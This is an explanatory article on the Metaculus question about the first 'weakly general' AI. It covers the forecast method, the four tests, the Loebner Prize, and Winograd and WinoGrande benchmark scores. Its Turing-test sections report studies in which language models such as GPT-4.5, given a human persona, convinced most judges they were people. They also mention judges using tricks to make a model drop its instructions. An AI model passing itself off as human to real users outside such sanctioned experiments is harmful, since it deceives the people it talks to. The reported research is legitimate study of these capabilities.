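# The Metaculus question on the first weakly general AI: its four tests, its resolution and its forecast from 2020 to 2026

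## What the question asks and how its forecast is made

On 18 January 2020 the forecasting website Metaculus asked its users when somebody would devise, test and publicly announce the first "weakly general" AI system. Metaculus uses this label for a single piece of software that can do four things: pass for a person in a typed conversation, work out what ambiguous pronouns refer to, score well on the mathematics part of the SAT (the American college admission exam), and learn an old Atari video game called Montezuma's Revenge. Bloggers and forum writers often report the users' combined forecast as the date of "AGI" (artificial general intelligence), which most people take to mean much more than these four abilities.

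Metaculus traces its origin to the physicist Anthony Aguirre, who also co-founded the Future of Life Institute, and the astrophysicist Greg Laughlin. The site asks its users for probabilities and combines them into a forecast, whereas a prediction market uses the price of shares that traders buy and sell in an outcome. Unlike an opinion poll's questions, those on Metaculus are supposed to have a right answer. When that answer is known, the administrators "resolve" the question, closing it with an official result, and every forecaster receives a score.

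### Forecasting a date

For a yes-or-no question, a Metaculus user gives one number between 0.1% and 99.9%. For a question that begins with "when", the user draws a curve over a timeline. Metaculus supplies a bell curve, which the user slides towards the dates that seem likely and makes wider or narrower depending on how unsure they are. Someone who thinks the event will come either very soon or only after decades can combine up to four bell curves and give each a weight. The area under the finished curve between two dates is the user's probability that the event falls between them.

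The score depends on the height of the forecaster's curve at the date that turns out to be right. Concentrating the curve on one year raises the score a lot if that year is correct and lowers it a lot otherwise, so a forecaster does best by drawing a curve that matches their beliefs.

Metaculus combines these forecasts into the community prediction, which it describes as a median of users' forecasts that gives more weight to recent ones. A median is the middle value when all values are put in order, so a few extreme forecasts barely shift it. The site excludes bots by default and hides the community prediction for a while after a question opens so that the earliest forecasts do not anchor later ones.

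With this method, the community prediction can move even when nobody changes their mind, as in an example Metaculus uses to explain what happens when a forecaster withdraws. Alex and Bailey answer a yes-or-no question on its first day with 80% and 60%, and the community prediction is 70%. Cedar joins on the second day with 20%, which makes Bailey's 60% the middle value. Then Bailey withdraws, only 80% and 20% remain, and the community prediction becomes 50%. It has dropped twenty points in four days. A forecast date can shift in the same way when people join or leave a question.

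By 31 August 2025, 1,674 users had made a forecast on Metaculus' *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised, tested* (2020). The median date was then 19 April 2027, meaning that the community prediction gave a 50% chance that the event would have happened by that day. The chance reached 25% by the lower quartile, 9 January 2026, and 75% by the upper quartile, 5 June 2030. Half of the probability therefore lay in the four years and five months between the quartiles.

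The curve was lopsided. The lower quartile came fifteen months before the median and the upper quartile more than three years after it, and 2.3% of the probability lay beyond the year 2200, where the timeline ends. The median, 19 April 2027, divided the probability in half, but it was not the day on which the users expected the event, or even the likeliest day. The lower quartile was only four months away at the time of the forecast. Some of the first quarter of the probability may even have fallen on dates already past, because the question resolves to the date on which the successful system first became public, and the ruling can come later.

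Metaculus reports that its community prediction had a Brier score of 0.108 on questions that resolved in 2021. The Brier score is the average squared gap between the forecast probability and the outcome, so a perfect forecaster gets 0 and one who always answers 50% gets 0.25. That is a good record, but the site was only about six years old at the time, so those questions had all resolved within about six years of being asked. It is weak evidence of how well the community can predict the date of an event that may be much further off and whose definition people still argue over.

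### The four tests and why the author chose them

Metaculus lists the question as number 3479 and gives its author only as Anthony (2020), very probably Anthony Aguirre. He set the question to close on 1 January 2200.

He began with a disagreement among experts. He cited one survey in which half of the AI researchers gave "high-level machine intelligence" a 50% chance of arriving by 2040, while a fifth did not expect the chance to reach 50% until 2100 or later. In another survey, the range from the 25% point to the 75% point ran from 2040 to well past 2100. He hoped that Metaculus users could narrow this considerably. He wrote in the original text of the question, Metaculus' *When will the first Artificial General Intelligence system be devised, tested*, that one obstacle was the difficulty of defining AGI. Metaculus already had a question about human-machine parity, which rested on one particular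 adversarial test. For the new question he wanted a definition that "connects more closely with established benchmarks", and he conceded that it set "an arguably somewhat lower bar".

Two people can agree on whether a system reached 90% on a benchmark without agreeing on what intelligence is. But a benchmark only stands in for the ability that people care about, and a system may pass it while lacking that ability outside the test. The range narrowed to less than five years between the quartiles by August 2025. It is hard to tell how much of the narrowing came from better forecasting and how much from an easier and nearer target, because the surveys had asked about a more demanding kind of machine and AI had advanced for another five years.

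In the wording of the original text, one system has to meet four conditions:

- It reliably passes a Turing test, in which a judge converses with a person and a machine and tries to tell which is which, of the type that would win the silver medal of the Loebner Prize, a contest for chatbots.
- It scores 90% or more on a robust set of Winograd schemas, which are sentences with an ambiguous pronoun that a reader resolves by common sense; the WinoGrande data set is the example given.
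- It reaches the 75th percentile of that year's students (a score of 600 in 2016) on the full mathematics section of an SAT from about 2015 to 2020, working from images of the pages and with fewer than ten SAT exams in its training data.
- It learns Montezuma's Revenge from the screen and the standard controls, and explores all 24 rooms on the equivalent of less than 100 hours of real-time play.

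Four specialised programs joined together would not count. If people disagree about whether a system qualifies, the question's author and two AI experts he chooses decide by majority vote.

The list of tests follows a remark that a typical college-educated human could easily complete all of them. Nothing in the question calls for expert knowledge or superhuman skill, but the remark fits some of the tests better than others. Any graduate can work out what a pronoun refers to and pass for human. But about three quarters of the students who sit the SAT score below the 75th percentile, and a typical graduate, some years out of school, might not clear that mark easily. Not everyone would find all 24 rooms of a game known for being difficult, either. The remark is best read as the level of difficulty the author had in mind, and none of the four thresholds depends on it.

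### From "Artificial General Intelligence" to "weakly general AI"

Metaculus originally asked when the first "Artificial General Intelligence system" would be devised, tested and "publicly known of". In later copies, the title refers to the first "weakly general AI system", and "publicly announced" has replaced "publicly known of". Our World in Data's *Date Weakly General AI is Publicly Known* (2020) has the new text. It is dated to the question's opening, but the copy is from March 2023. In it, the four conditions define an "AI system" instead of "an artificial general intelligence", and the passage about the difficulty of defining AGI and the lower bar is gone. The conditions and the rules for deciding are word for word the same, so forecasts from before and after the change concern the same event, and the record of the median date is continuous.

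Neither version of the text includes the date of the change, but other people's quotations place it in the fifteen months between the end of January 2021 and 18 April 2022. At the start of that period Cotra (2021), then an analyst at the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy, invited questions on the Effective Altruism Forum in *AMA*, and a commenter pasted in the definition, which still began with "an artificial general intelligence". By the end of it, the blogger Scott Alexander was explaining the phrase "weakly general AI" to his readers in *Mantic Monday 4/18/22* (2022) on Astral Codex Ten. The change may have come in the last few days, since a forum post with comments from 12 April 2022 is still titled *6 Year Decrease of Metaculus AGI Prediction* (2022), but this is weak evidence because many people kept saying "AGI" after the change.

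Metaculus gave no reason for the new title either. The most likely reason is that readers had complained for some time that the headline didn't match the question's criteria. In the discussion with Cotra, a participant asked why the site's median for "fully general AI" was 2035 when her own median for "transformative AI" (roughly, AI that changes the world as much as the industrial revolution did) was 2055. Cotra answered that part of the difference was probably the weaker definition on Metaculus. Another commenter said that people had made this mistake before, and that forecasters and the platform should do better at matching a question's headline to its criteria. In a comment on the April 2022 post, Ryan Carey similarly warned that the criteria came down to four tasks that were "already almost solved", and that solving them would not be enough to automate all human work. The new title addresses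 these complaints, but it is an inference that Metaculus changed it for that reason.

Changing the title but not the criteria also fits the site's policy on open questions. Metaculus compares resolution criteria to a legal contract, and its administrators are wary of edits that significantly change an open question's meaning, because such edits can hurt the scores of people who forecast under the old wording.

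The confusion continued after the title changed. Alexander told his readers that the label did not necessarily mean an AI equal to humans, let alone a superintelligent one. A day later, New Savanna's *Is the world coming to an end in 2033?* (2022) quoted that explanation in full, then half-jokingly tracked the median date from hour to hour as the date of "the apocalypse".

Metaculus has a separate, harder question, number 5121, about the first "general AI system", without the "weakly". According to the criteria in Longterm Wiki's *Metaculus AGI Question*, a system must, among other things, pass a two-hour adversarial Turing test with text, images and audio, assemble a detailed model car (or the equivalent) from written instructions, and average at least 90% on a broad set of questions from many fields. These tasks need only be possible for "at least some humans". Leong's (2023) *Metaculus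 Predicts Weak AGI in 2 Years and AGI in 10* calls the two systems "weak AGI" and "AGI", and the eight-year gap in its title gives an idea of how much the extra conditions matter to forecasters. The gap had shrunk by October 2025, when the median was 17 October 2027 for the weakly general system and June 2033 for the general one. "The Metaculus date for AGI" in an article could refer to either question, so readers need to check which one.

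## The Turing test criterion

To count as weakly general, a system must "reliably" pass "a Turing test of the type that would win the Loebner Silver Prize". Metaculus sets a score, a percentile or a number of rooms for each of the other three tests, but for this one it doesn't specify how long the conversation lasts, how many judges there are or what share of them the machine has to fool. Readers have to work these out from the history of the Loebner Prize, which is no longer held.

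The mathematician Alan Turing proposed the test in 1950, calling it the "imitation game". A judge exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine, both of which try to come across as the human, and the machine passes if judges cannot reliably pick out the person. Turing expected that by about 2000 an average judge would identify the machine correctly no more than 70% of the time after five minutes of questioning. He did not specify who the judges should be or how hard they should try, and people who have run the test since have made different choices.

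### The Loebner Prize and its silver medal

The American businessman Hugh Loebner sponsored a yearly contest based on Turing's idea, first held in 1991. Every year the program that the judges found most human-like won a bronze medal and a few thousand dollars, even if nobody had mistaken it for a person. Loebner also offered two larger prizes for a program that passed the test, a silver medal with $25,000 and a gold medal with $100,000, but nobody ever won either. According to the International Herald Tribune (2001), a program could win silver by fooling half of the judges in a typed conversation, but to win gold it also had to look and sound like a person.

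The rules changed from year to year. Those for the 2006 contest, announced a year ahead (Loebner Prize, 2005), give the most exact account of the silver medal. Four programs, four judges and four people called "confederates" take part. Each judge meets every program once, alongside a different confederate each time, and has 27 minutes to question the pair. Afterwards, the judges have 20 minutes to reread their transcripts. They then divide 100 points within each pair according to how human the two seemed, and must give one side at least 51, so there are no ties. A program wins silver if at least two of the four judges score it above the confederate. Loebner thought two such independent verdicts, against two different people, were enough to deserve the medal.

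Judges had five minutes with each pair in 2008 and 2009, and 25 minutes from 2010 onwards. According to IOL's *UK university holds AI test*, a news report on the 2008 contest, silver required a longer version of the test. That year's bronze winner, Elbot, fooled three of the twelve judges in five minutes. No program fooled any judge in the longer sessions of 2011 and 2015. The programs and judges were different in those years, so this is only weak evidence that a short conversation helps the machine.

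Few of the judges were specialists in detecting chatbots. The 2011 panel had a professor of AI and robotics, an academic who worked on knowledge representation and two journalists from science magazines, according to the University of Exeter's *Loebner Prize* (2011). The 2015 panel had two journalists, a film director and a writer. Exeter also ran a junior contest, in which the judges were school pupils who had ten minutes with each program and identified the machine every time. Programs were then so weak that a judge hardly needed any skill, so it is difficult to guess how the same panels would have done against a modern language model.

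### What the transcripts look like

The BBC (2015) reported live from the 2015 final, where its technology correspondent Rory Cellan-Jones was a judge. Each session lasted about half an hour. The winning program, Rose, claimed to be a computer security consultant and coped well with questions about its name and job. But when Cellan-Jones asked about its childhood, tried a knock-knock joke and complained about London house prices, Rose kept changing the subject. When he asked whether slugs got at its vegetables too, it replied that it was sad to think that fighting was built into human genes. He correctly identified all four programs by chatting in a messy, human way, and said he needed no more than two or three questions to do it.

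Before the finals, the organisers cut down the field with a fixed list of questions and no follow-ups. *AISB Loebner Prize 2018 Finalist Selection Transcripts* (Martin, 2018) contains eleven programs' answers to that year's 20 questions, each marked out of two. The questions included how to make toast and how many letters are in "abracadabra". The last three concerned Winograd schemas, the pronoun puzzles that also make up the second of Metaculus's four tests. One described a person who had to go to the toilet during a film "because it was too long" and asked what was too long. Four programs answered that it was the toilet. Only one program, Momo, answered both of the pronoun puzzles correctly, and it finished eighth. Tutor, which finished first with 27 points out of 40, gave no answer to either.

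The 2018 contest was the last with a panel of judges and human confederates. In 2019 the prize became part of a public-outreach event, as Swansea University's *Mitsuku wins 2019 Loebner Prize and Best Overall Chatbot at AISB X* (2019) describes, and visitors knew they were chatting with machines. The contest has not taken place since. Aguirre wrote his question in January 2020, after the format with judges had ended, so "would win" in the criterion has to refer to an imagined contest.

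Metaculus once had a question about the medal itself, *When will the Loebner Prize award a silver medal* (2021). It opened on 24 September 2021 and attracted five forecasters, whose median date was July 2031. Metaculus resolved it as "ambiguous", its label for a question with no clear answer. The resolution is often dated to March 2025 because the site listed the question as closing and resolving on 14 March 2025. But Metaculus later gave 27 October 2021 as the resolution date, with March 2025 only as the closing date. The 2021 date is more plausible, since the contest had already stopped and a question with five forecasters probably didn't stay open for long. Metaculus most likely chose this resolution because there was no longer a contest to award the medal, so it isn't evidence of whether an AI system could pass the test.

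### The administrators' reading

Metaculus's administrators partly clarified this criterion in a note that a forum commenter later quoted. They interpreted the silver medal as standing for "an adversarial test conducted by reasonably well informed judges", as opposed to judges who know little or nothing about the field. In an adversarial test, the judge looks for the machine's weak points instead of making small talk. As evidence, the administrators said that past contests had put Winograd schema questions to the chatbots.

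This evidence is weaker than it seems, because the Winograd questions in the 2018 transcripts come from the selection round, where the organisers put the same list to every program. The judges of the final did not write them. Unless the administrators had other transcripts in mind, they drew a conclusion about the final from a preliminary round. Still, the finals give some support to their reading. In the University of Reading's *Jabberwacky Transcripts* (2008), a judge opens a session with a trick question, asking whose hand you are holding if you shake hands. "Reasonably well informed" is also a fair description of a panel of academics and technology journalists, and it doesn't require every judge to be an AI expert.

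If the reading is right, this may be the hardest of the four tests, as *On the Loebner Silver Prize (a Turing test)*, a post of 7 May 2023 on the forum LessWrong, argued. The other three tests are fixed, whereas a judge who finds a weakness in a chatbot can keep asking about it. Four judges with 25 minutes each have 100 minutes to find one. In the writer's experience with a two-minute version of the game, even an unpractised judge could usually tell a person from a bot.

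The writer also pointed out that a chatbot has to hide what it can do. Steve Worswick, the creator of Mitsuku, which won the Loebner Prize more than once, had observed that a person who gave the exact population of Norway would not seem very human. The writer expected fine-tuning, or perhaps a well-written prompt, to solve this fairly easily. They thought a suitably tuned GPT-4 would probably be indistinguishable from a person on the 20 questions of the selection round, but saw the finals as harder. The community prediction then gave a 25% chance that a system would meet all four criteria by July 2024, and the writer found it hard to imagine how that could happen. July 2024 passed without Metaculus resolving the question.

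The point about follow-up questions is good and does not depend on how good chatbots were in 2023. But the post overstates the panels' skill when it describes the 100 minutes as questioning "by expert judges", because a panel that includes a film director is closer to the general public than that phrase suggests.

### Turing tests of language models

Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen, cognitive scientists at the University of California San Diego, have run the best-known series of Turing tests on language models. *Does GPT-4 pass the Turing test?* (2023) reported a public online test in which GPT-4, with its most successful prompt, passed in 49.7% of games, compared with 66% for real people and 22% for ELIZA, a simple rule-based chatbot from the 1960s. Seven months later, *People cannot distinguish GPT-4 from a human in a Turing test* (2024) reported a test in which participants talked for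 five minutes to either a person or a machine. They judged GPT-4 to be human 54% of the time, ELIZA 22% and actual humans 67%.

In both studies, judges assessed one conversation partner at a time. Loebner judges had to choose between two, which is usually harder for the machine. A program that seems human 54% of the time is at a disadvantage next to a person who seems human 67% of the time.

The third study, *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test* (Jones and Bergen, 2025), used this three-party design. The participants were 126 psychology undergraduates and 158 paid workers from the online platform Prolific. Each played eight rounds, sometimes as the judge and sometimes as the human "witness". The judge held two chats on a split screen for up to five minutes, sending the first message in each. The judge then chose the partner who seemed human, rated their confidence and gave a reason.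 Jones and Bergen analysed 1,023 games with a median length of 4.2 minutes and eight messages.

Jones and Bergen gave the models one of two prompts. In the short one, they told the model that it was about to take part in a Turing test and had to convince the judge that it was human, and they added practical information such as recent news. The "persona" prompt also described a nerdy, introverted 19-year-old who likes video games and internet culture, uses some slang, never ends a sentence with a full stop, mostly answers in fewer than five words and doesn't know very much about the world. Jones and Bergen had chosen this prompt and the two main models after testing five prompts and seven models. They also delayed each reply by roughly the time a person would need to read, think and type.

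When OpenAI's GPT-4.5 used the persona, judges picked it as the human in 73% of games (69% among the students and 76% among the Prolific workers). Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, with the same persona, was picked in 56%. Without the persona, the rates were 36% for GPT-4.5 and 38% for Llama. GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model that got only the short prompt, was picked in 21%, about the same as ELIZA.

### Comparing the experiment with the silver medal

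A win rate over hundreds of games is not the same thing as a medal from four judges, but it is possible to convert one into the other. Suppose that a machine has probability $p$ of beating the person in front of any one judge, and that the four judges decide independently. Under the 2006 rules, its chance of winning silver, which takes at least two of the four, is

$$1 - (1-p)^4 - 4p(1-p)^3.$$

The table applies this formula to the win rates that Jones and Bergen found.

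| System | Share of games in which the judge chose it as the human | Chance of fooling at least two of four such judges |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 with persona | 73% | 94% |
| Llama 3.1 405B with persona | 56% | 77% |
| A perfect imitation of a person | 50% | 69% |
| Llama 3.1 405B without persona | 38% | 49% |
| GPT-4.5 without persona | 36% | 45% |
| ELIZA | 23% | 23% |
| GPT-4o without persona | 21% | 20% |

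A machine that nobody could tell from a person would miss the medal by chance about three times in ten, while ELIZA would win it almost one time in four. A single win should therefore not count as passing "reliably", but requiring a win in every contest makes little sense, because even a perfect imitation could not do that. The sensible reading is a win rate of around half or more over many games. GPT-4.5 with the persona easily meets this standard in two separate groups of participants. Llama is a less certain case, because it won 65% of its games among the Prolific workers but only 45% among the students.

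The 23% for ELIZA partly reflects the judges. No program fooled anyone in the Loebner finals of 2011 and 2015, though all the programs there were newer than ELIZA. Jones and Bergen's judges either had too little time or were easier to fool. Many who judged ELIZA to be human did so because it didn't behave as they expected an AI to, and one didn't believe an AI would be so rude.

Rahimov, Zamler and Azaria (2025), in *The Turing Test is More Relevant Than Ever*, blame the set-up. Participants in the 2025 study switched between the roles of judge and witness, took no quiz to check that they understood the task and earned no bonus for a correct answer. Rahimov and colleagues tested one model in two ways. In the simple test, a judge chatted with a single partner for two minutes. In the enhanced test, the judge took a short quiz, then talked to a person and a machine at once for five minutes,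 and both the judge and the person got a bonus if the judge was right. When the model had instructions to act like a human, judges detected it in 18 of 41 simple games (44%) and 22 of 31 enhanced games (71%). Without those instructions, they detected it in 28 of 41 simple games (68%) and 27 of 29 enhanced games (93%).

The experiment shows that the same model can do much better or worse depending on how people run the test. It doesn't show which change made the difference, since the length, the number of partners, the quiz and the money all changed at once. It also provides little evidence about GPT-4.5, because Rahimov and colleagues used Llama 3.2 1B, which has about one billion parameters, compared with 405 billion for the Llama that Jones and Bergen tested. Even so, this small model fooled 29% of judges who had a financial reason to catch it.

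Rahimov and colleagues also object that a machine should never score above 50% in a Turing test, and that a higher score means something went wrong with the experiment. They direct this at the 2024 study, but the objection fails there because real people scored 67% and GPT-4 did not beat them. It is more interesting when applied to GPT-4.5's 73% in 2025. If judges had seen no difference between GPT-4.5 and a person, they would have been right half the time. They were right only 27% of the time, so they must have noticed some difference and drawn the wrong conclusion from it. A judge familiar with the persona might use the same difference to identify the machine.

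A main point of dispute is whether informed judges would do better. Judges made small talk in 61% of the games and tested the witness's knowledge or reasoning in only 12%. They did best when they said something strange to see how the witness would react, or tried typical tricks for making a language model drop its instructions. Few judges did this, but an adversarial judge would start with these methods. However, participants who knew a lot about language models or used chatbots every day were not consistently better at spotting them in 2025, although such knowledge had helped in the 2023 study. Jones and Bergen suggest recruiting experts in AI or psychology to find out whether anyone can reliably tell the models from people.

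The length of the conversations also weakens the comparison. At the pace of the 2025 games, a 25-minute session would contain almost 50 messages instead of eight. A persona that mostly answers in fewer than five words would be much easier to detect over that many messages. Rahimov and colleagues cite two three-party studies with longer conversations, both with older models. In an experiment by Temtsin and colleagues without any time limit, judges identified GPT-4 Turbo as the machine 97% of the time. In another by Restrepo Echavarría, with about seven minutes per session, they identified ChatGPT-4 in nine out of ten cases. Judges in Jones and Bergen's five-minute games identified GPT-4o 79% of the time. These results suggest that longer conversations are harder for the machine, but none of them are for GPT-4.5 with the persona.

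The persona is the least convincing reason to reject the result. Metaculus does not forbid instructions to the model, and pretending to be a particular person was normal in the contest. The 2006 rules required each program to introduce itself as a man called John or a woman called Joan. Jones and Bergen call whether the model or the prompt writer deserves the credit "a distinction without a difference", since somebody also had to write ELIZA's rules. However, GPT-4.5 did not pass without the persona, so someone who downloads a model and simply tells it to seem human may get a result closer to the 36%.

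### Has a system passed?

People who think the criterion has been met, such as the Wharton professor Ethan Mollick, who has said that GPT-4.5 meets it, can point to its wording. The criterion requires a test "of the type" that would win silver, and it does not include the word "adversarial". The 2025 study had the central features of such a test, since each judge exchanged typed messages with a person and a machine side by side and had to choose between them. The medal required a program to fool half of the judges, and GPT-4.5 fooled 73% in the study. Turing himself had five minutes in mind, and the contest used five-minute sessions in 2008 and 2009.

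People who deny it rely on the administrators' note and on how Loebner finals were run in the last years before Aguirre wrote the question, when judges had 25 minutes or more and were trying to identify the machine. Jones and Bergen say their own test had lay judges and a five-minute limit, and they accept that longer tests might be more demanding.

The second position is stronger as long as the administrators' reading stands, because none of these studies tested a capable model with informed judges for anything close to 25 minutes. This gap in the evidence does not amount to a failed test. GPT-4.5 dates from February 2025, and stronger models have come out since. Repeating the Loebner final with one of them would take four judges, four confederates and an afternoon.

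A Turing test can also be much stricter than the administrators require. In 2002 the inventor Ray Kurzweil bet the software entrepreneur Mitchell Kapor that a computer would pass a Turing test by 2029. *Will Ray Kurzweil win his 2029 Turing Test bet with Mitchell Kapor?* gives the terms, which include three judges and a total of 24 hours of interviews. Metaculus also has a question about a harder test, *When will an AI first pass a long, informed, adversarial Turing test?* (2022). In October 2025 its median date was 10 May 2029, about a year and a half later than the median for weakly general AI at the time. Because a system must pass the Loebner-style test to count as weakly general, forecasters as a whole seem to regard that test as clearly easier than a long, informed and adversarial one, despite the administrators' description. But only 175 people had answered the harder question, about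 a tenth as many as the main one, and the two groups may disagree about how fast AI is advancing.

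## The Winograd and SAT criteria

To pass the two written tests on Metaculus's list, a system must score 90% on a "robust version" of the Winograd Schema Challenge and reach the 75th percentile on the mathematics section of the SAT. These numerical pass marks should make it easier to say when a system has passed than it was for the Turing test. But the question also sets conditions on how the system takes each test, and the best-known scores come from tests that didn't quite follow those conditions.

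### How a Winograd schema works

The computer scientist Hector Levesque proposed the Winograd Schema Challenge in 2010 as a better test of understanding than Turing's. He named it after Terry Winograd, whose 1972 doctoral thesis contained the first example. A Winograd schema is a pair of sentences that differ in only one or two words, and the difference changes what a pronoun refers to. The most famous pair is Levesque's:

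- The trophy doesn't fit into the brown suitcase because it's too large.
- The trophy doesn't fit into the brown suitcase because it's too small.

The pronoun stands for the trophy in the first sentence but for the suitcase in the second. The two sentences have the same grammar, so a reader can't identify "it" from grammar alone and has to know that something may not fit because it is too big or because its container is too small. Most people work this out without noticing that the pronoun was ambiguous.

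*The Defeat of the Winograd Schema Challenge* (Kocijan, Davis and colleagues, 2022) lists the conditions a good schema has to meet. A pair about women who stopped taking pills because they were "pregnant" or "carcinogenic" doesn't qualify, since pills can't be pregnant and women can't be carcinogenic. A pair about a racecar that passed a school bus because it was going so "fast" or "slow" doesn't qualify either, since "racecar" and "fast" often appear together in ordinary text and a program could answer by counting how often they do.

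The examiner picks one sentence from each pair at random and asks what the pronoun refers to. A program that ignores the changed word, for example by always choosing the nearer noun, gives the same answer for both sentences and is right for only one, so it scores about 50%. People should score close to 100%. A researcher can also test a language model without asking it a question, by replacing the pronoun with each candidate and checking which of the two resulting sentences the model assigns a higher probability.

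### The original set

Good schemas are hard to write. Ernest Davis, a computer scientist at New York University, wrote most of the original collection in the summer of 2010, at about three an hour. The collection eventually grew to 150 schemas, and researchers usually test programs on 273 individual sentences from it. People got 92.1% right in one study and 96.5% in another.

The only contest based on the challenge took place at an AI conference in 2016. Six programs entered, and the best solved 58% of 60 pronoun problems, which was not much better than guessing. *What will be the best score in the 2019/2020 Winograd Schema AI* (Anthony, 2018; very probably Aguirre again), a Metaculus question about a later contest, attracted 77 forecasters, whose community prediction was 88.7. Metaculus resolved it as ambiguous at the end of 2020, most likely because nobody had held another contest. The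 question about the Loebner silver medal was later resolved as ambiguous too. Aguirre's January 2020 question on weakly general AI referred to a data set instead of a contest, so a system could pass without anyone organising an event.

GPT-2, an early language model from OpenAI, scored 70.7% on the original 273 sentences in 2019. In November of that year, two months before Metaculus opened its question, researchers at the Allen Institute for AI reported 90.1% on the same set with RoBERTa, a language model they had trained on a large number of similar problems.

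Trichelair and colleagues found in 2018 that 37 of the set's 273 sentences were solvable from word associations alone. One of them describes a tree that crashed through the roof of a house, and the speaker now has to get "it" repaired. People repair roofs much more often than trees, so a program can answer correctly without understanding the accident.

### WinoGrande and the meaning of "robust"

Researchers at the Allen Institute built a larger and harder set, *WinoGrande*, to deal with this problem (Sakaguchi, Le Bras and colleagues, 2019). They paid workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small jobs, to write pairs of sentences in the style of the originals. Each worker had to use a word from a randomly chosen how-to article, which kept the topics varied. The workers wrote about 77,000 sentences, and three other workers checked each one. The researchers kept a sentence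 if most of the checkers chose the right answer, found it clearly better than the alternative and agreed that word association was not enough to find it. About 53,000 sentences passed.

Word associations that no checker notices can still help a program, so Sakaguchi and colleagues also wrote an automatic filter called AfLite. It works as follows:

1. The researchers trained RoBERTa on 6,000 of the problems, which they then threw away.
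2. They used this model to turn each remaining problem into a list of numbers that represents its wording.
3. They trained 64 very simple classifiers, each on 10,000 problems chosen at random, to guess the answer from the numbers alone. Each classifier then made guesses for the problems it had not seen.
4. If at least 75% of the guesses for a problem were right, the problem was too easy. The filter removed up to 500 of the easiest and started again from the third step.
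5. It stopped when it found fewer than 500 such problems in a round.

The filter removed a pair about a monkey who loved to play with the balls but ignored the blocks because he found them "exciting" or "dull". "Loved" and "exciting" are both positive, and "ignored" and "dull" are both negative, so a program only has to match positive with positive or negative with negative. The filter kept a pair in which Robert woke up at nine while Samuel woke up at six, so he had "less" or "more" time to get ready for school.

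The filter left 12,282 problems, which Sakaguchi and colleagues divided into 9,248 for training, 1,267 for validation (checking a model during development) and 1,767 for the final test. They also released the easier problems for extra training, which brought the total to 43,972. People scored 94.0% on the final test. RoBERTa, the best program, scored 79.1% after training on about 41,000 problems. When the researchers gave it only the blank where the pronoun would be and the words next to it, it scored 50%, no better than guessing.

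RoBERTa's low score is partly due to the filter, which used a version of RoBERTa to identify problems that were too easy. But GPT-3, which wasn't used in the filtering, also did much worse on WinoGrande than on the original set, so the problems seem to be harder for language models in general.

Metaculus names WinoGrande only as an example and also accepts a "comparable data set" on which human performance is 90% or more. People score above 90% on the original Winograd set too, so only the words "robust" and "comparable" could exclude it. They most likely do, because otherwise RoBERTa would have met the criterion before the question opened. A "robust version" is best read as one whose makers have tried to remove the shortcuts.

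WinoGrande is less robust than its makers intended. Kocijan and colleagues found that 56% of the filtered problems had lost their partner sentence, whereas Sakaguchi and colleagues had reported a third. Without the partner, a program that ignores the crucial word is no longer certain to get half the answers wrong. Some problems can still be solved by association. In one, the doctor diagnoses Justin with bipolar and Robert with anxiety, and the reader has to say who had terrible nerves. The test that used only the words near the blank could not detect this shortcut, because the word "anxiety" comes earlier. Other problems contain their own answer or hardly make sense. In one, two men choose knives over guns for a duel because one of the weapons "could partially injure them".

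The human score of 94% also needs some care. Sakaguchi and colleagues gave each question to three workers and counted the majority answer. If each worker is right with probability $p$ and they make mistakes independently, the majority is right with probability

$$3p^2 - 2p^3,$$

which reaches 94% when $p$ is about 0.85. In practice, people probably stumble over the same badly written questions, so the accuracy of one person is likely to be somewhere between 85% and 94%. The 90% bar is therefore about as high as a person working alone would reach, and it may be a little higher.

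### Scores on the two sets

The table compares the main results with the 90% threshold. "Trained" means researchers trained the model on WinoGrande problems. "Prompted" means the model received only a handful of worked examples before the test.

| System | Method | Original set (273 sentences) | WinoGrande |
|---|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa (2019) | Trained | 90.1% | 79.1% |
| GPT-3 (2020) | Prompted | 88.6% | 77.7% |
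| T5, in a version by Khashabi and colleagues (2020) | Trained | – | 89.4% |
| UNICORN (2021) | Trained | – | 91.3% |
| PaLM (2022) | Prompted | – | 85.1% |
| GPT-3.5 (2023 report) | Prompted | – | 81.6% |
| GPT-4 (2023) | Prompted | – | 87.5% |
| People | | 92.1% and 96.5% | 94.0% |

GPT-3 came close to 90% on the original Winograd set but never reached it. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), the paper in which OpenAI introduced the model, reports scores of 88.3% with no examples, 89.7% with one and 88.6% with several. On WinoGrande, the set that Metaculus names, the scores were 70.2%, 73.2% and 77.7%, so even at its best GPT-3 got more than a fifth of the questions wrong. Ethan Mollick's claim that GPT-3 and GPT-4 met the two written tests is therefore too generous on the Winograd test.

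UNICORN was the first system above the bar on WinoGrande. Lourie and colleagues made it in 2021 by training Google's language model T5 on WinoGrande and several other common-sense benchmarks. Sakaguchi and colleagues had estimated from RoBERTa's rate of improvement that a model would need more than 118,000 training problems to match people. Within two years, UNICORN closed most of the gap with a different model and no additional WinoGrande problems. The criterion doesn't forbid training on the task, so UNICORN met this part of the question as worded. But it was built to choose between answers on common-sense benchmarks and could not have passed the other three tests, so it mainly shows that the bar is within reach.

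General-purpose models are more relevant, and GPT-4 narrowly missed the 90% threshold. OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) gives a score of 87.5% for the model before OpenAI trained it to follow instructions, with five examples in the prompt. If OpenAI used the 1,267 validation questions, GPT-4 got about 32 fewer right than it needed. The margin of error on that many questions is roughly ±1.8 percentage points, so the 2.5-point shortfall is unlikely to be bad luck.

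In March 2025, GPT-4's score was still the highest among the recent evaluations quoted in *WinoWhat* (2025), ahead of 83.7% for Google's Gemma 2 and 80.2% for Meta's Llama 2. Much stronger models now exist and would probably do better. But a system that read every sentence as people do would clear the bar by only a little, scoring around 94%, because most human readers disagree with the official answer on about 6% of the questions.

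### Test questions in the training data

A language model that saw the test during training may remember the answers instead of working them out. This is a serious problem for the original set, which has been online for more than a decade. Hundreds of articles on AI quote the trophy sentence, often with an explanation of the answer.

Sakaguchi and colleagues protected WinoGrande by keeping the answers to the final test secret. As a result, most researchers use the validation questions, whose answers are public. OpenAI checked its training data for copies of 1,000 WinoGrande problems by removing all spaces and symbols and searching for strings of 50 characters from them. It found matches for about 0.9% of the problems. Even if GPT-4 got all of those right, its score on the rest would be 87.4%, compared with 87.5% overall.

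The search cannot find reworded questions, and it does not show whether the answer appeared next to the question. *WinoWhat* paraphrases WinoGrande sentences, which allows another kind of check. A model that does well on the original sentences but badly on the paraphrases probably relied on the original wording.

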